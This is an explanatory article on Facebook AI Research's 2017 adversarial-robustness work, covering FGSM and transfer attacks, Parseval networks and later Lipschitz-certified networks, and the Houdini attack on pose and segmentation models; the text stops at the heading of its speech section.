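# Parseval networks, Houdini and mixup: Facebook AI Research's 2017 work on adversarial robustness and regularization

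## Adversarial examples at the start of 2017 and the researchers who took them up

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet enough to make the model answer wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. One of the systems they attacked was AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time. They altered photographs that it had labelled correctly until it labelled every one an ostrich. The average change was less than two steps on the 255-step brightness scale of a digital image.

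In 2017 Moustapha Cissé, a research scientist at Facebook AI Research (FAIR, now part of Meta), published three papers on this weakness with different groups of co-authors. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) limits how much each layer of a network can amplify a change to its input. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) introduces an attack for tasks such as speech recognition, where the usual attacks optimize the wrong quantity. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) trains networks on blends of pairs of examples. All three rely on definitions and attacks that other researchers had developed since 2013.

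### The most damaging small change

A neural network that classifies images takes the pixel values $x$, computes a score for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. It computes these scores through a stack of layers, each of which typically multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A loss function $\ell$ compares the scores with the correct label $y$ and returns a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training lowers the loss by using its gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes, to adjust the weights. An attacker can use the same approach to raise the loss by keeping the weights $W$ fixed and changing the input.

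Cisse and colleagues define the attacker's task as a maximization under a constraint. Written in terms of the change $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the input, it is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(g(x+\delta,\,W),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

where $g$ stands for the network's scores. The change $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\epsilon$ caps its size, and the altered input is $\tilde{x} = x+\delta$. Size depends on the choice of norm. The infinity-norm ($p=\infty$) is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the 2-norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Strictly, the formula picks out the worst input within the cap, whether or not that input changes the network's answer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, therefore speak of a "candidate adversarial image" until the network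 has actually got it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round: they fixed a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that produces it.

Both versions are hard to solve exactly for a deep network, and the optimization that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a shortcut. Near $x$, they replaced the loss with its first-order approximation, a flat slope:

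$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $g_i$ is now the rate at which the loss changes with input value number $i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in either direction, the attacker can maximize each term of the sum separately, by moving up by $\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and down by $\epsilon$ where it is negative. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the standard one-step attack:

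$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell).$$

Under the approximation, the loss rises by $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, and the attack requires one gradient computation. With the 2-norm, the same reasoning gives a step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient.

A made-up example shows why such tiny changes can matter. A linear model scores a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels for "cat" by multiplying each of the image's 150,528 values by a weight of either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ and adding the results. The score is $-3$, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 5%. Every value is then shifted by one brightness step, $1/255$ of the range, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. Each shift adds about 0.00004 to the score, and together they raise it by 5.9 to 2.9, which gives a probability of 95%. If the directions were random,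 most of the shifts would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.015.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed more generally that with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score can move by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. They tried the attack on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A maxout network (a type of neural network then popular) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

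Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, whereas earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear account as "currently generally accepted", but the strict form of that account has not held up well. If it were right, an image and its one-step adversarial example should lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the function bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The attack can still work, because it needs only a gradient that points in a roughly useful direction.

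### Many steps, and attacks from outside

The gradient at $x$ stops being a good guide once the input has moved some distance, so an iterative attack takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again, clipping the result to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel value by one brightness level per step. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they reported error rates of 63% to 69% under FGSM for $\epsilon$ between 2 and 32 brightness levels. An iterative attack that pushes the image towards the class the network rates least likely succeeded more than 99% of the time.

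Both kinds of attack are white-box attacks, meaning they need the network's gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to gradients and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Such an attacker can still often fool the network, because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Examples with the smallest perturbation that fooled one network fooled a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly half, the rate rose to 43%, and a network with different layer sizes trained on the same half as the first misclassified 98% of the examples. Random noise of the same size caused error rates under 3%.

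Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, turned transfer into a practical attack. They sent 800 queries to a commercial classifier, trained a simple substitute model on the answers, and made adversarial examples against the substitute. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of these examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that perturbations carry over between models because the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, and because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. The cat example makes this plausible. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first model's in only 60% of places. The attack on the first model still moves the second model's score by a fifth of 5.9, or about 1.2, which is nearly eighty times the typical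 effect of random noise.

The measurements agree but are not conclusive. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A network with much less linear units agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that when a substitute's gradient signs matched the target's less often, its adversarial examples also transferred less well. Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative examples transferred less readily than one-step ones, so an attacker without access to the target model had some reason to prefer the one-step attack, even though it was weaker in the white-box setting.

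### Ordinary training and the remedies people had tried

What a designer wants from a model $f$ is a low average loss over every input it might meet. Nobody knows that distribution, so training minimizes the average over the $n$ examples at hand:

$$R_\delta(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),\,y_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). The sum depends only on the model's behaviour at $n$ points, and a large enough network can bring it close to zero by memorizing them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network with a million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The formula doesn't constrain the model's output on inputs very close to a training image.

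Regularization refers to constraints or penalties in training that are meant to make a model behave better on data it has not seen. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and another common method adds random noise to the training inputs. It was natural to hope that these methods would also help against adversarial examples.

Weight decay and random noise did not help much. Szegedy and colleagues applied very heavy weight decay to a linear digit classifier. An attacker then needed perturbations about twice as large, but the classifier's ordinary test error rose from 7.4% to 20%. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks with noise of the same maximum size as the attack. The error on one-step adversarial examples was 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% without noise. The cat example suggests that this is because random changes mostly cancel, so training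 on them rarely exposes a network to the aligned perturbations an attacker would choose.

Adversarial training did better. Goodfellow and colleagues took half of the training loss from clean examples and half from FGSM examples, which they kept regenerating as the network changed. This cut the error on one-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also lowered the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, so adversarial training also looked useful as a regularizer.

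Kurakin and colleagues then scaled the method up to ImageNet, with one-step examples aimed at the least likely class. They measured how often the network's top answer was correct, here with a cap of 8 brightness levels on the attacks:

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step attack, towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
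| Iterative attack, away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Iterative attack, towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The network recovered almost all of its accuracy against the attack used in its training. It gained almost nothing against iterative attacks, and in one case it did slightly worse than the undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and produced no robustness. They suspected that robustness to iterative attacks might require much larger models.

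They also found a problem they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, in a way regular enough that a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The network is then more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. High accuracy under FGSM is therefore weak evidence of robustness, particularly for a network trained on FGSM examples.

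Even so, Cisse and colleagues described adversarial training in early 2017 as the "current mainstream approach". In May of that year, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reported another weakness in the one-step version. Examples made on an undefended model often fooled the adversarially trained model too, so an attacker did not need the trained model's gradients.

### The authors and the Paris laboratory

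Szegedy and colleagues had suggested but not tested penalizing the Lipschitz constant of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify the distance between two inputs. *Parseval Networks* took up this suggestion in April 2017. Its five authors, Cissé, Piotr Bojanowski, Edouard Grave, Yann Dauphin and Nicolas Usunier, all listed FAIR as their affiliation. They presented the work that year at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. For *Houdini*, in July, Cissé and Natalia Neverova of FAIR worked with Yossi Adi and Joseph Keshet of Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Facebook (2017) listed it among the company's papers at the NIPS conference. *mixup* followed in October. Its first author, Hongyi Zhang, was at MIT, and his co-authors, Cissé, Dauphin and David Lopez-Paz, were at FAIR. ML Anthology records its publication at the ICLR conference in 2018.

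The papers do not say in which city the FAIR authors worked. Facebook announced a Paris team on 2 June 2015, adding to its teams in Menlo Park and New York (Facebook, 2015). The Paris team started with six researchers and planned to have twelve within the year, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook opens AI research lab in Paris, first outside US* (2015). Other sources link three of the authors to that team: Cissé (TWIML AI, *Security and Safety in AI*, 2018), Usunier (Meta AI, *Nicolas Usunier*) and Lopez-Paz (Khipu, *David Lopez Paz*).

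Cissé grew up in Senegal, earned his doctorate in Paris in 2014 and joined Facebook in 2016, according to SenePlus' *Moustapha Cissé, Monsieur Intelligence Artificielle de Google en Afrique*. He left soon after the three papers. In June 2018 Dean and Cisse (2018), in *Google AI in Ghana*, announced a Google research centre in Accra that he would head, and Mensah (2019) reported that it officially opened in April 2019. Cissé also founded the African Master's in Machine Intelligence, a fully funded one-year degree that began in Rwanda in October 2018 with sponsorship from Facebook and Google, according to AIMS Rwanda's *African Master’s in Machine Intelligence*. Tech In Africa reports that he left the Accra centre in 2022. He went on to found Kera Health Platforms, a health technology company based in Senegal, and IHME's *Moustapha Cisse* lists him as its leader.

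## Parseval networks, April 2017, and later networks with bounded sensitivity

Adversarial training trains a network on the perturbations that one particular attack produces. Cisse and colleagues instead tried limiting how much any small change in the input can change the network's output, which doesn't require choosing an attack. They derived the limit from a bound on the loss.

### A bound on the damage

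Let $\Lambda$ be the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change on the way from image to class scores, and let $\lambda$ be that of the loss function. If an attacker moves the image by at most $\epsilon$, the scores move by at most $\Lambda\epsilon$, and the loss rises by at most $\lambda\Lambda\epsilon$. Averaging over all images gives

$$L_{\text{adv}} \le L + \lambda\,\Lambda\,\epsilon,$$

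where $L$ is the ordinary average loss and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the average loss when the attacker always finds the worst perturbation within the cap. For the usual log-loss and the 2-norm, $\lambda$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$, so the designer has only $\Lambda$ to work on.

In a plain stack of layers the constants multiply, because each layer can magnify the change passed on by the layer before it. Ten layers that each have a constant of 1.5 can magnify a change by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot magnify it. If the ordinary loss is 0.2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound on the adversarial loss is 8.4 for the first network and 0.34 for the second. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so a bound of 8.4 is too loose to be useful.

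The product is only an upper limit, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. A large product therefore doesn't prove that a network is fragile. A small $\Lambda$ isn't enough to make a network robust either, since dividing all the scores by 100 also divides $\Lambda$ by 100 but leaves every prediction as easy to overturn as before. This rescaling does little to improve the bound, because it raises the ordinary loss.

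Under the 2-norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the matrix's largest singular value. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and is the most common nonlinear step between layers, has a constant of 1. A convolutional layer slides a small filter along its input, so it uses each value several times. With a one-dimensional filter of width $2k+1$, this can multiply the constant by up to $\sqrt{2k+1}$.

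Residual networks need separate treatment because each block adds its input to the output of its inner layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are applied in sequence and add when functions are summed. A residual block whose inner layers have a constant of 1 can therefore double a change in its input, and twelve such blocks in a row can magnify the change 4,096 times.

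### Orthonormal rows and weighted averages

Cisse and colleagues imposed two constraints. The first keeps the rows of each hidden weight matrix $W$ close to orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1), so $WW' \approx I$, where $W'$ is the transpose and $I$ the identity matrix. This keeps all singular values of $W$ close to 1. Mathematicians call such matrices Parseval tight frames, which gave the networks their name. For convolutions, the layer also divides its output by $\sqrt{2k+1}$ to offset reading the same inputs repeatedly.

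Limiting the length of the rows would take less computation, but it isn't enough to keep the spectral norm small. A matrix with 100 identical rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of 10.

The second constraint replaces the sums in residual networks with convex combinations, which are weighted averages with non-negative weights that add to 1. If neither input to such an average magnifies a change, the average doesn't either. The network learns the weights, and after every training step the algorithm moves them to the nearest permitted values. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4.

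Neither constraint applies to the last layer, where ordinary weight decay limits the constant instead. The method therefore stops $\Lambda$ from growing with depth but doesn't set it to a specific value.

Making every matrix exactly orthonormal after each training step would have taken too much computation. Cisse and colleagues instead defined a penalty on the distance from orthonormality and took a single gradient step on it after each ordinary update:

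$$W \leftarrow (1+b)\,W - b\,WW'W.$$

The step changes each singular value $s$ separately, to $(1+b)s - bs^3$. A value of 1 stays the same, smaller values grow, and moderately larger ones shrink. Starting from 0.5, a step with $b = 0.5$ gives 0.6875, and three more steps give 0.999. But Cisse and colleagues used $b = 0.0003$ for CIFAR, and a step of that size moves 0.5 only to 0.5001. Reaching 0.99 would take about 8,300 steps, or some 21 of the 200 passes through the training images, even if the ordinary updates never reduced the value.

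For large fully connected layers, they reduced the computation further by applying the step to a random subset of the rows, and found that 30% of the rows worked well. In a fully connected network trained this way, the singular values of the two layers they plotted were tightly clustered around 1, whereas ordinary training spread them widely.

### The 2017 experiments

The main tests used wide residual networks, a strong image-classifier design of the time. The networks had 28 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 16 layers for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The baseline networks already used weight decay, batch normalization and dropout, which are standard training aids. The attack was the one-step FGSM.

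Cisse and colleagues measured the attack's strength by the signal-to-noise ratio, $20\log_{10}(\|x\|_2/\|\delta\|_2)$, so a lower number means a stronger attack. At 40, the perturbation's norm is a hundredth of the image's, and at 33 it is about a forty-fifth. They gave 30 as the ratio at which a person can see the perturbation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data and training | Network | Clean | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
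|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | Baseline | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| | Parseval | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Baseline | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| | Parseval | 96.08 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | Baseline | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| | Parseval | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | Baseline | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| | Parseval | 80.19 | 58.86 | 39.56 |
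| SVHN, standard | Baseline | 98.38 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
| | Parseval | 98.13 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval networks beat the baseline at every attack strength. At a ratio of 40, the largest gain was almost 11 points, on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training alone was more effective than the Parseval constraints against strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 33, it raised the baseline's accuracy from 67.21% to 84.87%, while the constraints raised it only to 69.10%. Parseval training did better against very weak attacks, reaching 72.43% on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 50, compared with 67.06% for adversarial training. Cisse and colleagues concluded that their constraints protect against very small changes to an image and that adversarial training helps against larger ones.

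They also recommended combining the constraints with adversarial training against strong attacks, but their own figures seem to conflict with this advice. At a ratio of 33, adding the constraints made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 51.78% to 39.56%. The weighted averages seem to contribute to the drop, since a version with orthonormal rows but ordinary sums reached 52.60%. Under standard training, however, that version did worse than the baseline at this attack strength on both CIFAR datasets. The table gives no measure of variation across repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

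The claims about accuracy on clean images also need correcting. Cisse and colleagues wrote that Parseval networks outperform the baseline on all datasets and reported 98.44% accuracy on SVHN, but their table lists 98.13%, a quarter of a percentage point below the baseline.

The experiments also don't match the theory. The constraints limit the 2-norm, but the attack was the infinity-norm version of FGSM. To first order, the 2-norm version raises the loss at least as much as a sign step of the same length, so the experiments didn't use the worst perturbation for the norm that the theory covers. One-step attacks are also weak tests in general. Cisse and colleagues didn't compute a certificate, meaning a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change a given prediction. The high accuracies show only that one attack failed, which is a much weaker result than a certificate.

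*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later training method, deep defense, outperformed Parseval regularization as an empirical defence on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Deep defense adds a penalty based on adversarial perturbations to the training loss.

### Slow orthogonalization and the limits of ReLU

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, recognized the Parseval update as a known procedure run very slowly. Björck orthonormalization, published in 1971, finds the orthonormal matrix closest to a given one by repeating a correction. In its simplest form the correction is

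$$W \leftarrow W\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}(I - W'W)\right),$$

which is exactly the Parseval step with $b = 0.5$. With $b = 0.0003$ the procedure still converges, but the ordinary updates can push the weights away faster than it pulls them back. Anil and colleagues saw this happen in their MNIST experiments, where the weights could end up far from orthonormal, particularly if training stopped early. This needn't contradict the tidy singular values of 2017, which came from a different network and dataset. It does mean that the constraint can't be taken for granted.

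The loose version still worked as a regularizer. In Anil and colleagues' tests, it lowered a ReLU network's error on MNIST from 1.61% to 1.43% and raised a wide residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.29% to 95.45%. These gains are modest, and dropout did better on MNIST, with an error of 1.27%.

To enforce the constraint strictly, Anil and colleagues ran two or three Björck iterations each time the network processed a batch, and 15 or more at the end of training. But this exposed a problem with ReLU. They proved that if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, a ReLU network whose slope has magnitude 1 almost everywhere must be linear. The slope keeps that magnitude only if no layer weakens the signal. Because ReLU sets negative values to zero, every unit that affects the output must stay positive for practically all inputs, and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged.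 Such a network cannot represent even the absolute value function $|x|$, which has a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it.

Without constraints, a network usually computes $|x|$ as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)$, and the last layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Each of these layers has a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so scaling both norms down to 1 leaves $|x|/2$, which is half as steep as $|x|$.

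Their remedy, GroupSort, replaces ReLU with an operation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so the vector they form keeps its length. With groups of two, a network can compute $|x|$ exactly. The first layer produces $(x, -x)/\sqrt{2}$, sorting turns this into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt{2}$, and a last layer with weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ returns $|x|$. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 arbitrarily closely, but their proof bounds the weights by the infinity-norm and leaves the 2-norm case open.

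The difference also appeared on real data, when they trained two MNIST classifiers with a permitted constant of 10. The steepest slopes of the GroupSort network came close to 10, while those of the ReLU network stayed nearer 8. GroupSort brought no benefit when the constraint was loose. With Parseval regularization on CIFAR-10, the version with groups of two reached 94.83% accuracy, slightly below ReLU.

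Strict networks can also work with ReLU, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such work. It cites a 2025 proof that suitable residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output function with a constant of 1. A layer of this kind subtracts a scaled ReLU term from its input. In one dimension it can compute $x + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$, which is $|x|$ again. This subtraction keeps the constant at 1 without the averaging that Parseval networks use.

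### From a penalty to a certificate

A network with a known Lipschitz constant can certify its own predictions. Take the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. A perturbation of length $r$ moves the scores by at most $\Lambda r$ in total, and this can close the gap by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\Lambda r$, when it lowers the first score and raises the second equally. The prediction is therefore safe against every perturbation shorter than

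$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,\Lambda}.$$

If $\Lambda = 1$ and the two top scores are 1.2 and 0.8, this radius is 0.28. Calculating it takes only one run of the network and no attack. A wrong prediction can also have a certificate, so certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which this radius is at least a chosen size.

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they enforce the constraint. Parseval networks are their example of regularization, where a penalty pulls the weight matrices towards orthogonality but competes with the training loss, so there is no strict limit on the Lipschitz constant. Later researchers mostly used parameterization, where the optimizer adjusts unrestricted numbers and a fixed formula turns them into a matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1. In the third approach, manifold optimization, the optimizer moves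 only among orthogonal matrices.

An exact constant is still not enough for useful certificates. Brau and colleagues note that a network trained without regard to its margins gives certificates that are correct but close to zero. Modern methods therefore use loss functions that reward a wide margin, whereas the 2017 bound assumed only the ordinary log-loss.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the third approach and scaled it to two billion parameters. Convolutions are awkward to keep orthogonal, so they replaced them with simple shifts, which move part of the data by one position and leave its length unchanged. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value of some of the channels. The table shows their best certified results at a radius of 36/255, the standard in this field, and one result at the much larger radius of 1.

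| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Certified accuracy has risen steadily. In Hu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 without extra images, a 2021 method certified 61.4% at the smaller radius and a 2025 method certified 70.6%. The guarantee still lowers clean accuracy. Even the network with 92.7% clean accuracy is well short of the 96.28% that Parseval networks reached in 2017 with no guarantee.

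The certified radius is also small, at a Euclidean length of 36 brightness steps across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. Attackers often cap the change to each value at eight steps, and shifting every value by that much gives a perturbation about twelve times as long.

The main rival method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the majority vote. It works with any network, but Hu and colleagues point out that it needs thousands of runs per image and that its guarantee holds only with high probability.

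Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, remain largely outside this work because a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Such a layer replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and it computes the weights from products of those same items. When the items are larger, the weights can shift faster and between values that are further apart, so no single factor limits how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. Researchers have built variants with a finite constant, for instance by replacing the products with distances, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

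Certificates can also be wrong because of how the software computes them. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one widely cited certifier that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the faulty program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common method of estimating the spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overestimates the safe radius.

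### The penalty in reinforcement learning

Cisse and colleagues had also reported that Parseval networks learned faster than the baseline. They suspected that near-orthonormal weights keep the optimization well behaved. Their networks also spread information over more dimensions. In the fourth layer of a fully connected network, it took 56% of the available dimensions to capture 99% of the variation, compared with less than 1% after ordinary training.

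*Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Cherif and colleagues, 2024) built on this benefit rather than on robustness. It studied agents that learn a sequence of tasks by trial and error. Networks trained this way often lose plasticity, meaning that each new task becomes harder for them to learn. Adding the penalty to the training loss improved results in a grid-navigation task, two simulated control environments and a set of robot-arm tasks. In the grid, agents trained with rival methods often never reached a new goal, while agents with the penalty made progress on almost every one. The penalty increased running time by 1.8% to 11.4%. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later included it in a benchmark of remedies for lost plasticity.

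The limit on sensitivity was a problem for this purpose, because an agent may need to react sharply to small differences. Chung and colleagues therefore left the last layer unconstrained and gave each unit in the other layers a learnable scale, which removes the Lipschitz limit. On the robot-arm tasks, these scales improved the results of agents with the penalty and worsened those of agents without it.

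## Houdini, July 2017, and the stronger attacks that followed

The attacks described so far raise the loss that a network minimizes in training. This works well in image classification, because a large enough rise in that loss changes the predicted class. In some other tasks, the training loss can rise without much harm to the result. In July 2017, Cisse and colleagues introduced Houdini, an attack for such tasks based on the measure people use to judge performance.

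### Tasks without a usable gradient

Speech recognition, human pose estimation and semantic segmentation are examples of structured prediction, in which the output has many linked parts, such as the words of a sentence, the positions of a body's joints, or the labels of an image's pixels. Each task has its own task loss, the measure people use to judge the results. For speech this is the word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript. For poses it depends on the share of joints the network places within half a head's size of the right position. For segmentation it is based on intersection over union, which for each class is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to that class, divided by the number that either the network or the correct labelling assigns to it.

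All these measures depend on counts, so they have no useful gradient. If a tiny change to a photograph moves a predicted elbow by a tenth of a pixel, the number of correct joints almost always stays the same, and the gradient is zero. When the predicted elbow crosses the permitted distance from the true one, the count jumps.

Designers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a differentiable stand-in for the task loss. A pose network, for example, produces a map of likely positions for each joint, and training reduces the squared error over all the maps' pixels. An attacker who raises this error may waste much of the perturbation on parts of a map that don't affect where its peak lies, or on a joint that is already wrong. In classification, theory ties the usual surrogates closely to accuracy. Cisse and colleagues pointed out that nobody had such a guarantee for the surrogates common in structured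 prediction. One of these is the CTC loss for speech, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the correct letters over a recording.

An older alternative, the probit loss, averages the task loss over many randomly altered copies of the network. It follows the task loss closely, but estimating a stable gradient takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network.

### How the Houdini loss works

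Let $g(x,y)$ be the score that the network gives to answer $y$ for input $x$. Let $y$ be the correct answer, $\hat{y}$ the predicted one, and $\ell(\hat{y},y)$ the task loss. The Houdini loss is

$$\bar{\ell}_H = \Pr_{\gamma\sim N(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y)-g(x,\hat{y})<\gamma\,\big]\cdot \ell(\hat{y},y).$$

The first factor is the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds the score gap, which is the correct answer's score minus the predicted answer's. Suppose the correct transcript scores 4, the predicted one scores 5, and half the words are wrong. The gap is −1, and a draw exceeds −1 with probability 0.84, so the Houdini loss is 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42.

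A probability cannot exceed 1, so the Houdini loss is a lower bound on the task loss. It approaches the task loss as the wrong answer's lead grows, and with a lead of 3 the probability is 0.999.

The gradient is cheap because it involves only two scores. Writing $\Delta$ for the gap,

$$\frac{\partial \bar{\ell}_H}{\partial g(x,\hat{y})} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\Delta^2/2}\;\ell(\hat{y},y),$$

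and the derivative for $g(x,y)$ is the same with a minus sign. The task loss enters as a plain number, so nobody has to differentiate it, and one backward pass through the network does the rest. But the exponential fades quickly. Without the task loss, the factor is 0.40 at a gap of 0, 0.24 at a gap of 1 in either direction, and 0.004 at a gap of 3. The bound is therefore tightest where the gradient has almost disappeared.

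In practice, the fading of the gradient matters less than it seems, because attackers usually keep only the gradient's sign or rescale it to a fixed length. When an attack compares a single pair of answers, either operation also removes the effect of the task loss, which only scales the gradient. The direction of the step then depends only on the two scores. The task loss can still shape the perturbation when an attack sums over many parts, such as joints or pixels, because it sets their relative weights.

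If the network's answer is fully correct, the task loss and the gradient are both zero, so an attack cannot start. Cisse and colleagues solved this by setting $\hat{y}$ to a different answer. For poses, they used the highest-scoring position that counts as wrong, and for speech, the phrase "Forty Two" for every recording.

### Poses and street scenes

The pose experiments used a stacked hourglass network, a leading design at the time, and 3,000 validation images from the MPII dataset. After 100 iterations, the Houdini attack cut the share of correct joints from 89.4% to 0.57%, while an attack on the training loss cut it only to 24.12%. The wrong poses often looked plausible, with left and right limbs swapped or joints taken from several people.

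For segmentation, Cisse and colleagues attacked a pretrained network on the validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. In both tasks they tested untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, and targeted attacks, which push the network towards a chosen one. The table gives perturbation size as the root-mean-square change per pixel. "Halfway" is the point where 50% of joints are correct, or where the segmentation score has dropped by 50%. "End" means convergence or 300 iterations.

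| Attack | Training loss, halfway | Houdini, halfway | Training loss, end | Houdini, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Segmentation, targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini's clearest gain was in untargeted pose attacks, where the final perturbation was about half as large and did more damage. In segmentation, the untargeted perturbation was about 30% smaller at the halfway point. Houdini had no advantage by the end of the targeted segmentation attacks, contrary to the abstract's claim of less perceptible perturbations "in all cases".

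Targeted attacks could still produce striking results. One made a network predict that a standing person in a photograph was lying down, and another made a network label a street scene so that the labels formed the shape of a minion, the cartoon character.

### Speech

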